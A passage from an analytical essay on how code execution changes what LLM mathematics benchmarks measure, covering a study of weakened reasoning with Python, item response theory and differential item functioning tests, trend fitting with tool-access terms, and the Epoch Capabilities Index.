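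Each pair of numbers in the table gives the text-only result, then the result with Python. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-5 chose the solution with Python.

| Model | Correct answers | Miss rate | Win rate with Python | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0% → 28.7% | 45.7% → 49.9% | 41.4% | 93.0% → 88.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% → 27.0% | 48.1% → 49.9% | 45.6% | 88.6% → 85.9% |
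| o4-mini | 45.1% → 64.4% | 45.5% → 47.6% | 50.9% | 73.6% → 67.9% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% → 71.9% | 38.8% → 43.8% | 44.0% | 57.5% → 50.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3% → 25.1% | 54.2% → 56.6% | 47.3% | 65.0% → 68.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% → 45.7% | 40.2% → 40.9% | 45.4% | 81.5% → 78.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% → 40.5% | 50.9% → 52.8% | 58.6% | 77.9% → 57.8% |
| Average | 37.8% → 43.3% | 46.2% → 48.8% | 47.6% | 76.7% → 71.1% |

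Python raised average accuracy by 5.5 points, but most of the rise came from o4-mini, which gained 19.3 points, and Claude Opus 4, which gained 12.5. The other five models gained an average of only 1.3 points. Among them, GPT-5 gained 4.4 and GPT-4.1-mini lost 1.3.

With Python, the written solutions were worse on average by all three measures. Every model left out more of the reference steps, and six of the seven had lower step scores. GPT-5 also found more errors of logic, assumption and strategy in nearly all the models' solutions, and fewer errors in algebra and arithmetic. The gap between a model's solutions with and without Python tended to widen as it ran more code.

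One of the paper's examples shows what can go wrong. The task is to find every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash worked through a few cases by algebra, then ran a program that checked all the pairings up to some limit and found the sets starting at 1, 2 and 6. The model wrote that this "strongly suggests these are the only solutions" and stopped without proving it.

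The answer is correct, but the search leaves infinitely many larger sets unchecked. A short argument closes the gap. If the smallest number is *n*, the largest possible product of a pair is (*n* + 4)(*n* + 5) = *n*² + 9*n* + 20. The other two products add up to at least

*n*(*n* + 3) + (*n* + 1)(*n* + 2) = 2*n*² + 6*n* + 2,

which is the larger of the two whenever *n* is more than 6. Only six starting values remain, and a program can check them all. With this bound, the search becomes part of a complete proof. Without it, the model has a correct guess with good evidence behind it.

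### How far to trust the judged reasoning

The two models that gained the most from Python, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, were also the only two whose Python solutions won more than half of their comparisons. This doesn't fit the simple view that Python improves answers but worsens reasoning. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues report that text-only models win "up to 41.5% more often". That figure comes from GPT-4.1-mini, whose text-only solutions won 58.6% of comparisons and whose Python solutions won 41.4%. Claude Opus 4 had nearly the reverse result.

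Several of the differences could also be due to chance. If GPT-5 compared two solutions only when both had the right answer, there were at most 451 comparisons for o4-mini and fewer than 300 for four of the other models. With 451 comparisons between equally good solutions, the win rate would typically differ from 50% by about 2.4 points, so o4-mini's 50.9% is a tie. By the same calculation, chance could explain the results for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Gemini 2.5 Flash is borderline. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 still did clearly worse with Python, and Claude Opus 4 did clearly better.

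GPT-5 was used in nearly every part of the study. It selected the problems, compared the solutions, counted the missing steps and classified the errors, and it was also one of the seven models tested. When two of the researchers labelled 40 problems themselves, both agreed with only 76.2% (16 of 21) of GPT-5's "helpful but not sufficient" labels, so perhaps a quarter of PYMATH doesn't belong there. The step scores don't depend on GPT-5, but they rank it last in text even though it answered the most problems correctly. The researchers note that the models that produce such scores struggle with long chains of reasoning. Claude Opus 4 alone accounts for about half of the average fall in step scores, yet when GPT-5 compared Claude's solutions, it chose the Python ones.

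The miss rate is lower for solutions that resemble the reference, which generally follows a derivation by hand. A program that tests every triple in Problem 15 of the 2025 AIME I would prove the answer, assuming the code is correct, but would contain almost none of the steps in the solution by cases. Even the text-only models left out 46.2% of the reference steps in solutions with correct answers. A missing step can mean a gap in the argument or a different method, and the researchers acknowledge that the measure may penalise valid alternatives.

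Comparing solutions only when both are correct leaves out the problems where Python matters most, including at least 193 that o4-mini solved with Python but failed in text. The selection may also affect the miss rates and step scores. If each average covers all the problems that the model solved in that condition, the Python average probably includes more hard problems, where solutions are longer and have more steps to leave out. Difficulty could also explain part of the link with the number of tool calls, since a model is likely to run more code on harder problems.

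The researchers picked the ten most suspicious solutions from each model to check by hand. These had correct answers, but GPT-5 had preferred the text-only version, the step scorer had flagged errors, and many reference steps were missing. Two of the researchers found tool-induced myopia in 38 of the 70 solutions (54.3%). So the failure is real, but this figure doesn't estimate how common it is among ordinary solutions. The automatic measures also raised a false alarm in almost half of the cases they marked as worst.

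A final experiment suggests that much of the weakness in the written solutions comes from habit. The researchers told GPT-4.1 to treat code and its results only as hints and to derive the solution by mathematical reasoning. The new solutions beat the model's ordinary Python solutions in 52.7% of comparisons, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%, close to the text-only 24.6%. They then trained the model on pairs of solutions with the same results, one well reasoned and one that relied too heavily on code. The trained model won 58.2% of comparisons with the original and answered 27.6% of the problems correctly. Training improved the written reasoning but barely changed accuracy, so final answers are a poor guide to the quality of the reasoning.

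### Matching the score to the claim

Text-only answers don't settle claims about reasoning either. Epoch AI gave Grok 4 an IMO problem that asks for the smallest number of attempts that guarantees a snail can cross a board with hidden monsters. In ten tries, the model gave the right number several times, each time with an invalid strategy. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* explains that IMO graders judge the rigour of the proof even when a problem asks for a number. Claims about usefulness also need evidence from outside the benchmarks, because a contest score can't show how much time a model saves. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes mathematicians who used AI to finish in a day what would once have taken weeks or months.

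The right score for a claim is the one measured under the condition the claim describes. If the claim is about how the model reached its answer, someone must also grade the solution.

| Claim | Condition for the score | Suitable problems | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can calculate and solve problems unaided | Text-only, without search | AIME, HMMT | None for answers of this kind; harder numbers for arithmetic in general |
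| The model can reason rigorously unaided | Text-only, without search | Problems that ask for a proof | Grading of the full argument by experts |
| The model can get the right answer | The tools that its users will have | Problems like the ones its users face | A full statement of the tool condition |
| The model is good at choosing what to compute | With Python, and text-only for comparison | FrontierMath, PYMATH | A check that code alone doesn't solve the problems |
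| The model is useful to a mathematician | With Python, and usually with search | FrontierMath, open research questions | Mathematicians' own judgement of the results |
| The model is better than students at a contest | The contest's own rules | The contest's problems | Evidence that the test works the same way for models and students |

GSM8K needs a small adjustment. To support a claim about reasoning, it is acceptable to require every model to use a calculator, but a full interpreter is harder to justify because it can also run loops and searches that a student would have to think through.

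When the only published score was measured under the wrong condition, the analyst has to weaken the claim or leave the score out. o4-mini's 99.5% on AIME 2025 supports the claim that the model answers nearly every problem of that kind correctly when it has Python. To track unaided reasoning, the analyst has to find a text-only score for the same model or treat the value as missing.

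## Testing for a change problem by problem

If code execution changes what a benchmark measures, it should help much more on some problems than on others. This difference isn't visible in a total score, but it can be seen in results for individual problems. An analyst can use those results to test statistically whether the benchmark still measures the same thing.

### One equation for both conditions

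Item response theory, the standard mathematics of educational testing, models the chance that a particular test-taker solves a particular problem. With a term for code execution, the equation for model *m* and problem *i* is

logit P(correct) = *a*<sub>*i*</sub>(*θ*<sub>*m*</sub> − *b*<sub>*i*</sub>) + *γT* + *δ*<sub>*i*</sub>*T*.

Here *θ*<sub>*m*</sub> is the model's ability and *b*<sub>*i*</sub> is the problem's difficulty. The discrimination *a*<sub>*i*</sub> is positive and measures how sharply the problem separates strong models from weak ones. *T* is 1 when the model can run code and 0 when it answers in text alone. The shift *γ* applies to every problem, and *δ*<sub>*i*</sub> is the extra shift for problem *i*. The *δ*<sub>*i*</sub> add up to zero, so *γ* is the average shift.

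If the *δ*<sub>*i*</sub> are all equal, they must all be zero. Code then makes every problem easier by the same number of logits, and a single constant relates the two conditions. If the *δ*<sub>*i*</sub> differ, the order of difficulty can change, and the gain from code depends on which problems are on the test.

Under this equation, running code doesn't change the models' ranking. It helps every model equally on a given problem, so the stronger model is more likely to solve each problem with or without code. The ranking can change only if the help also depends on the model. The paired comparisons on GSM8K suggest that it does, since using programs lowered text-davinci-001's score and raised text-davinci-002's. A realistic analysis therefore gives each model its own *γ*.

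These cases correspond to different strengths of measurement invariance. Even a uniform *γ* violates the strictest form, which allows no general difference in difficulty. Sühr and colleagues describe a weaker form, metric invariance, which requires only that success on each problem depend equally strongly on ability in both groups (here, that *a*<sub>*i*</sub> stay the same). A test can meet this requirement even when the *δ*<sub>*i*</sub> are very unequal. It then measures the same ability in both conditions, but no single constant converts one score into the other.

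### An invented test with 30 problems

The numbers in this example are invented. A model attempts 30 problems many times in each condition. A program can solve ten of the problems by enumeration, which means trying every possibility.

| Problems | Text-only | With code | Shift in logits | *δ*<sub>*i*</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 that yield to enumeration | 40% | 90% | +2.60 | +1.68 |
| 20 others | 60% | 62% | +0.08 | −0.84 |
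| All 30 | 53.3% | 71.3% | +0.92 on average | 0 on average |

The ten problems go from being the hardest on the test to being the easiest. They account for nearly all of the 18-point rise in the total.

Now suppose the test has only two such problems and 28 others. With the same model and interpreter as before, the total rises from 58.7% to 63.9%, a gain of 5.2 points, and *γ* falls from 0.92 to 0.25. If *s* is the share of problems that enumeration can solve, the gain in this example is 2 + 48*s* points, so it depends partly on the problem mix. The gain from tools on one year's AIME may not carry over to the next year's, even for the same model.

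Code made the 20 ordinary problems slightly easier, although the −0.84 in the table makes it look as if they became harder. The value is negative only because the *δ*<sub>*i*</sub> must add up to zero and ten of them are large. Testers usually avoid this by choosing anchors, problems that they expect to behave the same way in both conditions, and measuring every other shift from those. With the 20 ordinary problems as anchors, the other ten become 2.52 logits easier relative to them, and no problem appears to have become harder.

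Code execution can change how models rank. A second invented model is better at mathematics than the first but worse at writing programs, so code execution raises its score only from 50% to 60% on the enumeration problems and from 65% to 67% on the rest.

| Test | Condition | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 enumeration problems, 20 others | Text-only | 53.3% | 60.0% |
| 10 enumeration problems, 20 others | With code | 71.3% | 64.7% |
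| 2 enumeration problems, 28 others | Text-only | 58.7% | 64.0% |
| 2 enumeration problems, 28 others | With code | 63.9% | 66.5% |

The second model leads in three of the four rows. The exception is the row where code is available and helps on a third of the problems.

### The standard methods

A problem has differential item functioning (DIF) if test-takers of equal ability from different groups have different chances of solving it. A difference in average scores between the groups is not DIF, since one group may have higher ability.

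The Mantel–Haenszel method sorts test-takers into bands of similar ability and compares the groups only within each band. To apply it to code execution, an analyst treats runs with code as one group and text-only runs as the other. For one problem, let *A*<sub>*k*</sub> and *B*<sub>*k*</sub> be the numbers of right and wrong answers with code in band *k*, let *C*<sub>*k*</sub> and *D*<sub>*k*</sub> be the same for text-only, and let *n*<sub>*k*</sub> be the total. The method estimates the odds ratio

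*α* = Σ<sub>*k*</sub>(*A*<sub>*k*</sub>*D*<sub>*k*</sub>/*n*<sub>*k*</sub>) / Σ<sub>*k*</sub>(*B*<sub>*k*</sub>*C*<sub>*k*</sub>/*n*<sub>*k*</sub>),

and ln *α* is the problem's shift in logits. If the bands come from total scores within each condition, the matching removes most of the common shift *γ*, and what remains is close to *δ*<sub>*i*</sub>.

Logistic regression does the same job without bands. For each problem, the analyst fits

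logit P(correct) = *β*<sub>0</sub> + *β*<sub>1</sub>*s* + *β*<sub>2</sub>*T* + *β*<sub>3</sub>*sT*,

where *s* is the estimated ability. A non-zero *β*<sub>2</sub> means that code shifts the problem for everyone, and a non-zero *β*<sub>3</sub> means that it helps strong and weak models differently.

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to language models. It compared OpenAI's models with Anthropic's on HarmBench, a set of prompts that try to get a model to do something harmful. On some prompts, models with the same overall tendency to refuse behaved differently depending on who had built them. Most of these differences disappeared when the researchers matched the models on the relevant type of prompt instead of the total. If a test mixes several abilities, matching on the total can produce DIF that really reflects differences in which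 abilities are stronger in each group.

Comparing tool conditions is easier, because the same model can take the test in both conditions and be matched with itself. The term *a*<sub>*i*</sub>(*θ*<sub>*m*</sub> − *b*<sub>*i*</sub>) is identical in the two runs and cancels, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate it. If every model makes one attempt in each condition, the Mantel–Haenszel ratio reduces to the number of models that go from wrong to right on the problem, divided by the number that go from right to wrong. These are the counts used in McNemar's test, but taken across models for one problem instead of across problems for one model. The result estimates *γ* + *δ*<sub>*i*</sub>, and the analyst subtracts the shift of the anchors.

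To test all the problems at once, the analyst fits the full equation twice, first with every *δ*<sub>*i*</sub> set to zero and then with all of them free. If the *δ*<sub>*i*</sub> are zero, twice the difference in log-likelihood roughly follows a chi-squared distribution. Its degrees of freedom are the number of problems minus one, or 29 for the invented test. This approximation is poor for small samples. Stewart and colleagues instead simulated 5,000 sets of results without any DIF and based their cutoff on the largest values that arose by chance. This also limits false alarms, since 30 separate tests at the 5% level would give one or two on average.

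### How many models and problems a test needs

No minimum group size has been established for language models. Stewart and colleagues required at least eight models per group, a rule they call pragmatic, not validated. That left 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic. They decided against fitting separate item parameters for each group because nobody had shown that such small groups could support it.

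Suppose an analyst uses paired runs to test all 30 problems and wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm. A problem then needs 11 changes, all in the same direction, to show a significant effect. If a problem goes from 40% to 90% across models and no model gets worse on it, about 22 models will produce 11 changes. A problem that goes from 60% to 62% would need about 300 models to produce even six changes, the fewest that can pass a single test at the 5% level. Paired runs can therefore detect large effects of code on a problem, but detecting small ones would take more models than anyone is likely to test.

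Repeated attempts are an easier way to get precision. With 16 attempts in each condition, one model's rise from 40% to 90% on a problem is about 3.5 standard errors. But this result applies only to that model. Closely related models add less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones, because they tend to share strengths and weaknesses.

Discrimination is the hardest quantity to estimate. According to *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), if every model that solves a problem is stronger than every model that fails it, the estimate of *a*<sub>*i*</sub> grows without limit, because a steeper curve always fits better. Small samples make this more likely. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points to simulations that give a reason to check whether a method can recover known item values at the sample sizes usual in AI evaluation. An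 analyst can do this by choosing *δ*<sub>*i*</sub> values, simulating results for the available models and problems, and seeing whether the fit recovers the chosen values.

Grouping the problems also helps. Instead of 30 separate *δ*<sub>*i*</sub>, the analyst estimates one extra shift for all the problems that can be solved by enumeration and uses the rest as anchors. Someone has to label the problems before looking at the scores, or the labels will just reproduce the results. The labels could come from the ratings of algorithmic friendliness that Lin and Xu collected or from PYMATH, although a language model produced both.

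### Evidence from other changes of condition

*CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) groups problems by difficulty to test whether newer models have improved especially on hard ones. It uses results for 66 models on 1,055 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench that people had labelled easy, medium or hard. Its equation includes a single extra shift, which applies only to hard problems and only to models released since September 2024. The estimated shift is about 0.40 logits, which raises the share of hard problems solved from roughly 18% to 25%.

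Meng and colleagues could not estimate this shift and the discrimination of the hard problems together. Newer models are also stronger, so a steeper curve for hard problems fits the data about as well as a special gain for newer models. The sign of the estimate depended on the starting values in the fitting software. They therefore estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems alone, held it fixed, and tried a range of assumed values for the discrimination. Paired runs with and without code avoid this difficulty because both conditions include models of the same ability.

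Meng and colleagues also warn against reading too much into gains measured in percentage points. In data from METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, recent gains seem to have shifted towards harder tasks. They largely reproduced this pattern by assuming a single rising ability with no special gain on hard tasks, because scores on the easy tasks had little room left to rise.

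*KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested models on 339 mathematics problems from the Korean college entrance exam, with little reasoning and with a lot. Extra reasoning raised accuracy most on problems that students found moderately hard. The same shift in logits on every problem could produce this peak, since adding one logit raises a score of 50% by 23 points but a score of 95% by only 3. Code execution could likewise add more points on some problems than on others even if the *δ*<sub>*i*</sub> were all equal, so the gains need to be compared in logits.

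The closest thing to an invariance test on a mathematics benchmark compares problems across languages. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave 102 open models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters, the same 250 school word problems in 11 languages. For each language, they used the quarter of the problems with the most stable difficulty ranking as anchors. Of the remaining problems, an average of 48.3% were significantly easier or harder than in English, after correction for the language's overall difficulty. This share ranged from 34% to 63% across languages, and the average shift was 1.14 logits, enough to raise the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 76%. If none of the anchors had shifted, about 36% of the whole set would be affected. Translation doesn't change a problem's mathematics, but a code interpreter can replace much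 of it, so adding one could plausibly shift at least as many problems.

Nobody seems to have published such a test for code execution. Paired scores suggest that the *δ*<sub>*i*</sub> are unequal. Codex gained more than five times as many logits from programs on GSM-HARD as on GSM8K, and in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, checking answers with code helped far more in number theory than in geometry. However, both comparisons are between groups of problems, and in the second, the model could already run code before it used code to check its answers. A proper test would need results for each problem from a few dozen models, with and without code execution, but most published tables give only totals.

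### What a flagged problem means

A DIF analysis doesn't show why a problem shifts, and a shift isn't always a fault. Exam designers have long known this from tests for people. Dhar and colleagues cite research from 1999 that traced DIF in translated aptitude tests to changes in linguistic difficulty, question format and cultural familiarity. In *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, Maeda and Lu (2025) analysed 42,180 English and mathematics questions for American students in grades 3 to 11, training language models to predict from a question's wording how much it favoured one group of students. Many of the words that mattered to the predictions belonged to minor topics that the designers had included on purpose, so removing the flagged questions would have removed some of the intended content.

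A large *δ*<sub>*i*</sub> may count against an AIME score obtained with Python, but a FrontierMath problem's author may have intended it. Someone who knows the purpose of the test has to read the problems that the statistics flag.

### Whether mathematics tests measure one ability

The equation assumes that a single number, *θ*<sub>*m*</sub>, describes a model's ability. Researchers check such assumptions with factor analysis, in which they look for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. A test loads on a factor if its scores depend on that factor.

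Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reviews two earlier studies of this type. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 34 tasks and found three factors. GSM8K and MATH both loaded on the factor they called reasoning, but so did tasks unrelated to mathematics. The analysis also fitted poorly, scoring 0.70 on an index where 0.90 is the usual minimum. Ilić and Gignac used 591 models and expected to find separate factors for abilities such as quantitative knowledge. They could not get an acceptable fit that way, so they settled on a model in which one general factor accounted for about two-thirds of the variation.

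If mathematics tests measure a distinct ability, their scores should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on other subjects, such as history. Neither study shows this, so their results could equally reflect one mathematical ability behind GSM8K and MATH or a broader ability that isn't specific to mathematics.

Kearns suspected that the general factor mostly reflects the size of the models. The thesis analyses 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles that contains no standard mathematics test. An ordinary factor analysis found one factor that explained 72% of the shared variation. When the analysis included model size and converted the scores to a scale much like logits, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a stand-in for size. But converting the scores without including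 size gave almost the same split, 41%, 37% and 14%, so the change of scale probably explains most of the difference. Finding a single ability in raw percentages may therefore be partly a result of using percentages.

At the other extreme, *Beyond Scores* (2026) estimates 35 separate abilities for each of 41 models on three mathematics benchmarks. A table made beforehand lists the abilities each problem requires, so the number 35 is an assumption of the method rather than a result.

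None of these studies compared scores with and without code execution. To do so, researchers could enter each mathematics test twice, once text-only and once with code, for the same set of models. If the scores with code shared a factor that the text-only scores lacked, another skill, such as programming, would be affecting them. In that case, no value of *γ* could convert a model's score with code into an estimate of its text-only score.

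## Entering tool access into a fitted trend

After labeling every score in a series with its tool condition, the analyst has to decide how the fit should account for that condition. The same scores can give very different rates of progress, because each way of fitting them estimates a different quantity.

In the formulas below, *y* is the logit of a score, *t* is the model's release date in years, and *T* is again 1 with tools and 0 without. The fit estimates a starting level *α*, a yearly rate *β* and a shift *γ* for tools. Because *y* is computed from the total score, *γ* averages over shifts that may differ from problem to problem.

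| Choice | Formula | Question it answers | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all scores | *y* = *α* + *βt* | How fast have published scores risen, for whatever reason? | It counts the arrival of tools as steady progress |
| Keep one condition | *y* = *α* + *βt*, using only rows with the same *T* | How fast have scores risen in this condition? | It discards data, and the series ends when testers drop the condition |
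| Fit two series | *y* = *α*<sub>*T*</sub> + *β*<sub>*T*</sub>*t* | Do the two conditions have different rates? | Each line rests on few scores, perhaps from different kinds of model |
| Add a level shift | *y* = *α* + *βt* + *γT* | What rate do the conditions share, and how much do tools add? | It assumes that tools always add the same amount |
| Let the shift vary | *y* = *α* + *βt* + *γ*<sub>*m*</sub>*T* for model *m*, or *γ* + *δt* in place of *γ*<sub>*m*</sub> | Which models gain most, and is the gain growing? | It needs models tested both ways |
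| Treat the tool version as a separate benchmark | *y* = *a*<sub>*b*</sub>(*C*<sub>*m*</sub> − *D*<sub>*b*</sub>) for model *m* on version *b* | What single ability best explains both versions? | It needs scores that link the versions, and it counts the test twice |
| Take the best score | *y* = max(*y*<sub>text</sub>, *y*<sub>tools</sub>), then *y* = *α* + *βt* | How fast has the best result on record risen? | It rewards models that testers tried in more settings |

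The separate-benchmark formula applies the item response equation to whole tests instead of single problems. *C*<sub>*m*</sub> is the model's ability, and *D*<sub>*b*</sub> and *a*<sub>*b*</sub> are the difficulty and slope of version *b* of the test. If the versions with and without tools have the same slope, tools make the test easier by a fixed amount, as in a level shift. If the slopes differ, the gain from tools changes as models improve.

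### An invented series

The numbers in this example are invented. Testers score a new model every six months, using text alone through year 1.5 and with tools from year 2.

| Year | Condition | Logit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Text-only | −2.0 | 12% |
| 0.5 | Text-only | −1.5 | 18% |
| 1 | Text-only | −1.0 | 27% |
| 1.5 | Text-only | −0.5 | 38% |
| 2 | With tools | 1.5 | 82% |
| 2.5 | With tools | 2.0 | 88% |
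| 3 | With tools | 2.5 | 92% |

A least-squares line through all seven logits rises by 1.64 a year. A line with a level shift fits every score exactly:

*y* = −2 + 1.0*t* + 1.5*T*.

The fit that includes tool access, *T*, gives a rate of 1.0 logit a year and a tool gain of 1.5 logits. The pooled rate is higher because the runs with tools came later. *T* is 0 for the first four runs and 1 for the last three, so a line fitted to *T* over time has a slope of 3/7 a year, and the pooled rate is 1.0 + 1.5 × 3/7 = 1.64. If testers had spread the runs with tools evenly over the three years, that slope would be zero and the pooled rate would also be 1.0.

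A good overall fit does not rule out the mistake, since even the pooled line accounts for 95% of the variation in the logits. The mistake is visible around the change of condition, where the line passes 0.64 logits above the last text-only score and 0.54 logits below the first score with tools.

Fitting only the text-only scores gives a slope of 1.0 logits a year, and so does fitting only the scores with tools. The two lines are parallel here, 1.5 logits apart. Fitting each model's best score gives 1.64 again. Testing the three later models without tools as well wouldn't change this, because their text-only scores would presumably be lower and so wouldn't be used.

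An analyst who treats the tool version as a separate benchmark can't estimate both its difficulty and the ability of the three later models from these seven scores. No model took both versions, so raising both quantities by the same amount would leave every predicted score unchanged. The level-shift line avoids this problem only by assuming that ability rises in a straight line. Without that assumption, the analyst needs models that took both versions, or other tests that link the earlier and later models.

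Including the level shift also makes the estimates less precise. Real scores scatter around any line, and when tool access changes once and never changes back, its effect is hard to separate from the effect of time. With the dates in this example, the standard error of the yearly rate is twice what it would be if tool access were unrelated to date.

### When the rate changes as well

Suppose that at year 2 models also start to improve by 2 logits a year instead of 1, and that tools still add 1.5 logits. The published scores with tools are then 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. An analyst who assumes a pure level shift might extend the text-only trend to 0, 0.5 and 1.0, and credit everything above it to tools. The differences are 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5, so the analyst reports no acceleration and an average tool gain of 2.0 logits, which is half a logit too high.

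Fitting the rate and the shift together doesn't solve this. Least squares happens to give the correct shift, 1.5, but its single rate of 1.29 a year is too fast for the early models and too slow for the later ones. Fitting two separate lines would show the steeper rise after year 2, but not whether the models improved faster or gained more from their tools.

The table shows four possible histories, each with numbers for years 2, 2.5 and 3, in that order. The text-only logits are what the models would have scored if anyone had tested them that way.

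| History after year 2 | Text-only logits | Tool gain | Published logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | 0, 0.5, 1.0 | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 |
| Models improve faster, and tools add less each time | 0, 1.0, 2.0 | 1.5, 1.0, 0.5 | 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 |
| Models improve faster | 0, 1.0, 2.0 | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 |
| Tools add more each time | 0, 0.5, 1.0 | 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 | 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 |

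The top two histories both produce the original series, so a trend with a level shift can fit perfectly even when the underlying rate has doubled. A shrinking gain is plausible, since programs added less to a GPT-3-era model's score once it reasoned better in words.

Testing one model with and without tools at year 2 would not settle the matter, because its text-only logit is 0 in every row. The test would still be worth running because it could reveal a sudden improvement in the models themselves. If the text-only logit were 1.0 instead of 0, tools would account for only 0.5 of the 1.5-logit jump. To learn about the later rate, the analyst also needs to test a model both ways at year 3. A text-only logit of 2.0 would mean the models had sped up, and 1.0 would mean they had not.

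A sudden jump can also look like an acceleration. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) tests for accelerations by fitting a line that can change slope once, at a date estimated from the data. In its capability scores, which combine 38 benchmarks, the slope rises in April 2024 from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. That is a factor of 1.95, just short of the factor of 2 required to count as an acceleration. In simulated data without any acceleration, the method's false-positive rate averaged 38%, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series.

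Those simulations contain no level shifts, but the invented series shows how one could mislead an analyst. If the two parts of the fitted line have to meet, the best fit to the original seven scores bends upward at about year 1, from 1.0 to 1.9 logits a year. The series actually has constant progress and a jump when tools arrive in year 2, so the analyst would get both the kind of change and its date wrong.

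Reasoning models pose a similar problem in real data, because they also changed how models produce answers. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* treats the 2024 change as a 90% increase in the growth rate of a single series, and notes that it roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. In another analysis, Epoch AI fits two series and finds that the best scores have risen by 14 index points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models that don't reason. Without reasoning models, the field might have gained more than 6 points a year, because developers may have neglected other models to put their best efforts into reasoning ones.

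### Letting the gain differ between models

The gains on GSM8K alone ranged from −1.34 to +1.10 logits, so a common *γ* often describes individual models poorly. But if every model with tools has its own *γ*<sub>*m*</sub> and no text-only score, the fit can match each score with tools perfectly by adjusting that model's *γ*<sub>*m*</sub>, so these scores add nothing to the estimate of the trend.

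A compromise is to assume that the gains vary around a common average, usually following a normal distribution with mean *γ* and standard deviation *τ*. The size of *τ* can be estimated from models tested both with and without tools. A model with only a tool score is then assigned the average gain, with an uncertainty of about *τ*, so it counts for less in the trend than a model with a text-only score.

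The gain from tool access may not shrink steadily as models get stronger. Before collecting data, Starace predicted that the gain from scaffolds would shrink, but the results went the other way. On the harder GAIA questions, leaving out runs affected by the software fault, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 28 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7, 22 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 6 for GPT-5.5. The differences followed the developer more than the strength of the model. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the interpreter, but it gives an analyst who adds a term for date a reason to estimate its sign from the data rather than assume it.

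### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the separate-benchmark formula to combine many tests into one scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*a*<sub>*b*</sub>(*C*<sub>*m*</sub> − *D*<sub>*b*</sub>)</sup>),

which is the same as saying that the logit of the score is *a*<sub>*b*</sub>(*C*<sub>*m*</sub> − *D*<sub>*b*</sub>). Each model has a single capability value, its ECI, and a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

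The fit estimates all these numbers together from the scores alone, without release dates or training compute. Epoch AI then rescales the values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. Scores of exactly 0% or 100% have no finite logit, so Epoch AI enters them as 0.1% and 99.9%. Values for old models can change slightly when new results arrive, because Epoch AI refits everything at once.

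The formula has no term for tools, so the treatment of different settings matters. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* states that the index takes a model's highest score on each benchmark across evaluation settings, to capture the upper end of what the model can do. It gives thinking effort and the company hosting the model as examples of settings, but doesn't mention tools. Epoch AI combines results only when the models share a name and release date.

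Because the rule takes the best score on each benchmark separately, one capability value can combine scores from different settings. An earlier Epoch AI data table, which still listed settings separately, shows OpenAI's o4-mini scoring 19% on FrontierMath with medium effort and 17% with high effort. The current rule would use the 19%, even if o4-mini's best scores on other benchmarks came from high effort.

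Picking the highest score also favors lucky runs. Suppose several settings are equally good and scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, the best of two scores will be 1.7 points too high, and the best of four 3.1 points. A model tested in many settings therefore gets a small advantage over one tested once.

The earlier table also shows how much a setting can matter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an ECI of 138.1 without extended thinking and 142.5 with a large thinking budget. At the frontier's rate of 14 points a year, that difference equals almost four months of progress. Giving each setting its own value, as that table did, keeps such differences visible. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, likewise fits each level of thinking effort as a separate test-taker.

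The same could be done for tools in two ways. If "AIME with Python" is entered as a separate benchmark, Python makes that test easier for every model by the same number of index points. If "o4-mini with Python" is entered as a separate test-taker, Python raises o4-mini's capability on every test it takes in that condition, but may raise another model's by a different amount. The results for Codex, which gained far more on large-number arithmetic than on ordinary word problems, fit separate benchmarks better. However, Ho and colleagues point out that dividing one benchmark into two similar ones effectively doubles its weight.

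Taking the best score also has practical limits. Ho and colleagues took the maximum score across settings, but left out the many specialised scaffolds for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, because a model tuned to one benchmark would get a capability value that doesn't represent its other abilities. However, their data from outside sources generally came from different scaffolds for different models.

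### From a jump in score to index points

A change in the logit of a score equals the benchmark's slope times the change in capability, so

change in index points = change in logits / *a*<sub>*b*</sub>.

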